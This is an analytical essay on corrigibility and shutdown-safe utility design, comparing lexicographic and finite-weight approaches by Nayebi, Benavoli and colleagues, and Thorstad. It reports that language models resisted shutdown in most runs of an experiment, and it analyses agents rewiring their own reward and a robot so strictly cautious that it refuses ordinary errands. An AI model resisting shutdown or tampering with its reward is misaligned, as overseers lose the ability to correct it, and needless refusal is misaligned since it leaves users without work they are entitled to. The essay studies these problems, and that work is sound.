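In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi suggests two remedies. One rounds every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.05, the penalty treats an impact of 0.0005 as 0.05, and a weight of 41 is enough again. The other is a hinge penalty, which applies only to the impact above a margin τ. This doesn't restore the loss gap by itself, because an impact can exceed τ by an arbitrarily small amount.

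The margin does help with a different problem. Theorem 1's proof assumes that the assistant can always find a true message that leads to zero impact, but most useful tasks change something. Suppose an approved task has an unavoidable impact of 0.05 and being switched off has none. With the example weights, the penalty for the task's impact is 0.05 · 41 = 2.05, while the task can be worth at most 2 more than shutdown. The assistant would then choose whichever true message makes the human most likely to switch it off, although a corrigible agent isn't supposed to seek its own shutdown. A margin of 0.1 removes this incentive because an impact of 0.05 no longer incurs a penalty.

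### A best reply to any human

Theorem 1 describes the assistant's best policy against a given human policy, not an equilibrium, but its argument for waiting works against every human policy. Waiting instead of acting always raises U1 by 2, so the loss gap can't shrink to zero as it did for the bank and its attacker. If the human is also a strategic player, the assistant waits in every equilibrium. Deference therefore doesn't cause the jumps in best replies that leave some lexicographic games without an equilibrium.

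The same holds with several assistants, because each one's deference depends only on its own move. This is like charging each owner of the flood barrier for its own neglect. The impact utility is less robust, because the smallest impact can vary with the human's policy. The assistant updates its beliefs on the human's reply, and how much it learns from an approval depends on how carefully the human approves. A value of α4 that is large enough for one human may therefore be too small for another.

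Deference also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In Nayebi's counterexample, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth and then takes the harmful action. Nayebi guarantees an expected task utility of at least zero by assuming that the human switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is worth at least zero on average.

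### One number or five

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent earns nothing after shutdown, catastrophic states earn positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. An agent that maximises total reward will rewire itself if it can. This seems to rule out Nayebi's own design, since its weighted sum of five utilities is a single number.

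Nayebi replies in the workshop version that the gaps between the weights make the safety utilities dominate the task, and that the design therefore avoids the impossibility result. The gaps do make them dominate, but the weighted sum is still a single number. If rewiring could replace the whole sum with a constant twice its maximum, an assistant that maximised the result would rewire itself too. An agent with strict priorities would do the same if rewiring raised its first utility.

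The two theorems differ in their assumptions. The game in Theorem 1 has no rewiring action, and its shutdown utility isn't fixed at zero. The assistant also gets utility for waiting, whereas the impossibility proof considers rewards that favour staying on. The workshop version adds a penalty for changing the assistant's own values, which deters rewiring if the assistant judges the change by its present values.

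*The Oversight Game* (2025) calls Nayebi's design a lexicographic utility framework, and Nayebi's workshop slides urge developers to move away from single-utility objectives. But the theorems concern finite weights. When utilities are bounded and gaps are fixed, one number is enough to reproduce the choices of strict priority, even though representing strict priority's ranking of all gambles requires a list of numbers, as in Hausner's theorem.

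### Many rounds

Nayebi's Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to several rounds, with a discount factor γ for later ones. Correcting one move may change everything that happens afterwards. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every later utility swings from its maximum to its minimum, so each margin must exceed

2γ · B_max/(1 − γ), where B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5.

For the example weights, B_max is 191. At a discount factor of 0.9, every margin would have to exceed 3438, but the smallest is 0.05.

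Larger weights can't fix this. The impact margin Δ3 is always below α4, and B_max is always above 4α4, so the condition requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1. The discount factor γ must therefore be below 1/9. At that level, the assistant values a reward two rounds away at most about 1% as much as an immediate one. If the smallest impact is 0.05, γ must be below about 0.006. Nayebi acknowledges that a larger α1 isn't enough once γ reaches 1/2 and suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping the task reward affects only 1 of the 191 units in B_max.

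A different argument gives a much milder condition for an exactly optimal assistant. Suppose that after any history the assistant can continue with perfect safety scores. If it is about to fail, switching to the safe continuation gains at least |c_min| · α4 now and costs at most 2Bα5/(1 − γ) in present and future task utility. Failure is therefore never optimal if

α4 > 2Bα5/(|c_min| · (1 − γ)).

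With B = 1, α5 = 1 and a smallest impact of 0.05, the threshold is 400 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4000 at 0.99. The threshold is again Δu/δ, where Δu now covers all the task utility still to come. Δu excludes the safety terms because they are already at their maximum.

### The argument for infinite priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that no fixed finite weight is enough. They describe each choice by a pair, [a, x], where a is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on, and x is what it does about its task. The robot must always obey the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. Its preferences about shutdown and about the task must also be independent of each other, which makes its utility a sum of one part for a and one for x.

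They first show that the value of shutting down must depend on the instruction. Let d be the largest difference in utility between two ways of doing the task. If the values were fixed, shutting down would have to be worth at least d more than staying on for the robot to obey an instruction to shut down, and at least d less for it to obey an instruction to stay on, which is impossible. The solution is a bonus M for following the instruction. For a single task, any finite M above d works.

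The bonus M must grow with the number of tasks. If each task is worth between 0 and 1, a robot that could complete three by ignoring the instruction needs a bonus above 3 to obey, and a thousand tasks require a bonus above 1000. The number of tasks has no limit, so no finite M is always enough, and Benavoli and colleagues consider making M infinite. But then infinity plus a good result equals infinity plus a poor one, and an obedient robot has no reason to do its task well. They conclude that the robot needs a lexicographic utility with obedience first and the task second. Obedience then outweighs any number of tasks, and the robot still uses the task utility to choose between equally obedient options.

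They recognise that strict priority can make a robot too cautious when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

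### When a finite weight is enough

The argument about many tasks shows that a designer needs a limit on total task utility to choose M. Designers can often set such a limit, so the argument doesn't require M to be infinite. A robot that does at most 1000 tasks, each worth between 0 and 1, needs a bonus just above 1000. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an endless series of these tasks is worth at most 100, so any bonus above 100 is enough. A designer can also cap the total directly, but the robot gains nothing from further work once it reaches the cap.

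The other requirement is a minimum loss gap. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot either obeys or doesn't, so the gap is 1. Suppose a delivery robot can take a tunnel in which a stop signal has a 0.001 chance of not getting through. If the tunnel saves time worth 1 and the robot's penalty for missing the signal is M, it avoids the tunnel only when M exceeds 1000. If the robot can make the chance of missing the signal arbitrarily small and still save the same time, no finite weight is enough.

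A clear shutdown instruction can still fail to arrive, so the driving problem also applies to shutdown. Under strict priority, the robot avoids the tunnel if there is any risk of missing the signal there, even if the detour takes a week. A designer who can accept a 0.001 chance of a missed signal should set that as the limit and use a hinge penalty.

Learning errors are also a problem for strict priority. Suppose two plans are equally obedient, but their learned obedience scores differ by 0.000001. Under strict priority, the robot chooses by this meaningless difference and ignores the task. With a weight of 1000, the difference counts for only 0.001 and rarely changes the choice. Rounding the obedience scores removes the problem but creates a loss gap, so a finite weight also works if total task utility is bounded.

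Strict priority is more convincing when obedience is a yes-or-no matter and nobody can limit the value of the tasks. The designer also doesn't have to estimate Δu. A mistake in that estimate could be serious if the robot later finds tasks far more valuable than anyone expected.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether shutdown is as difficult as these designs assume. Thornley proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent that prefers the expected results of staying on will try to prevent its button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that a request can change preferences, as when a dog wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may be disastrous. Benavoli and colleagues' bonus depends on the instruction in much the same way, but this does not determine how large the bonus must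 be.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three 2025 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%, so a strict priority stated in words greatly reduced resistance but didn't guarantee obedience. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

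Thorstad's other concern is the "safety tax", the performance that a safe design gives up. One proposal trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In a small grid world where pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, such an agent randomises between the two lengths, however many more coins the longer run offers. Nayebi's design also has a safety tax. With the illustrative weights above, the penalty for an impact of 0.05 outweighs the entire range of task utility. Raising α4 from 41 to 80 makes the guarantee more tolerant of errors, but it also raises that penalty to twice the range.
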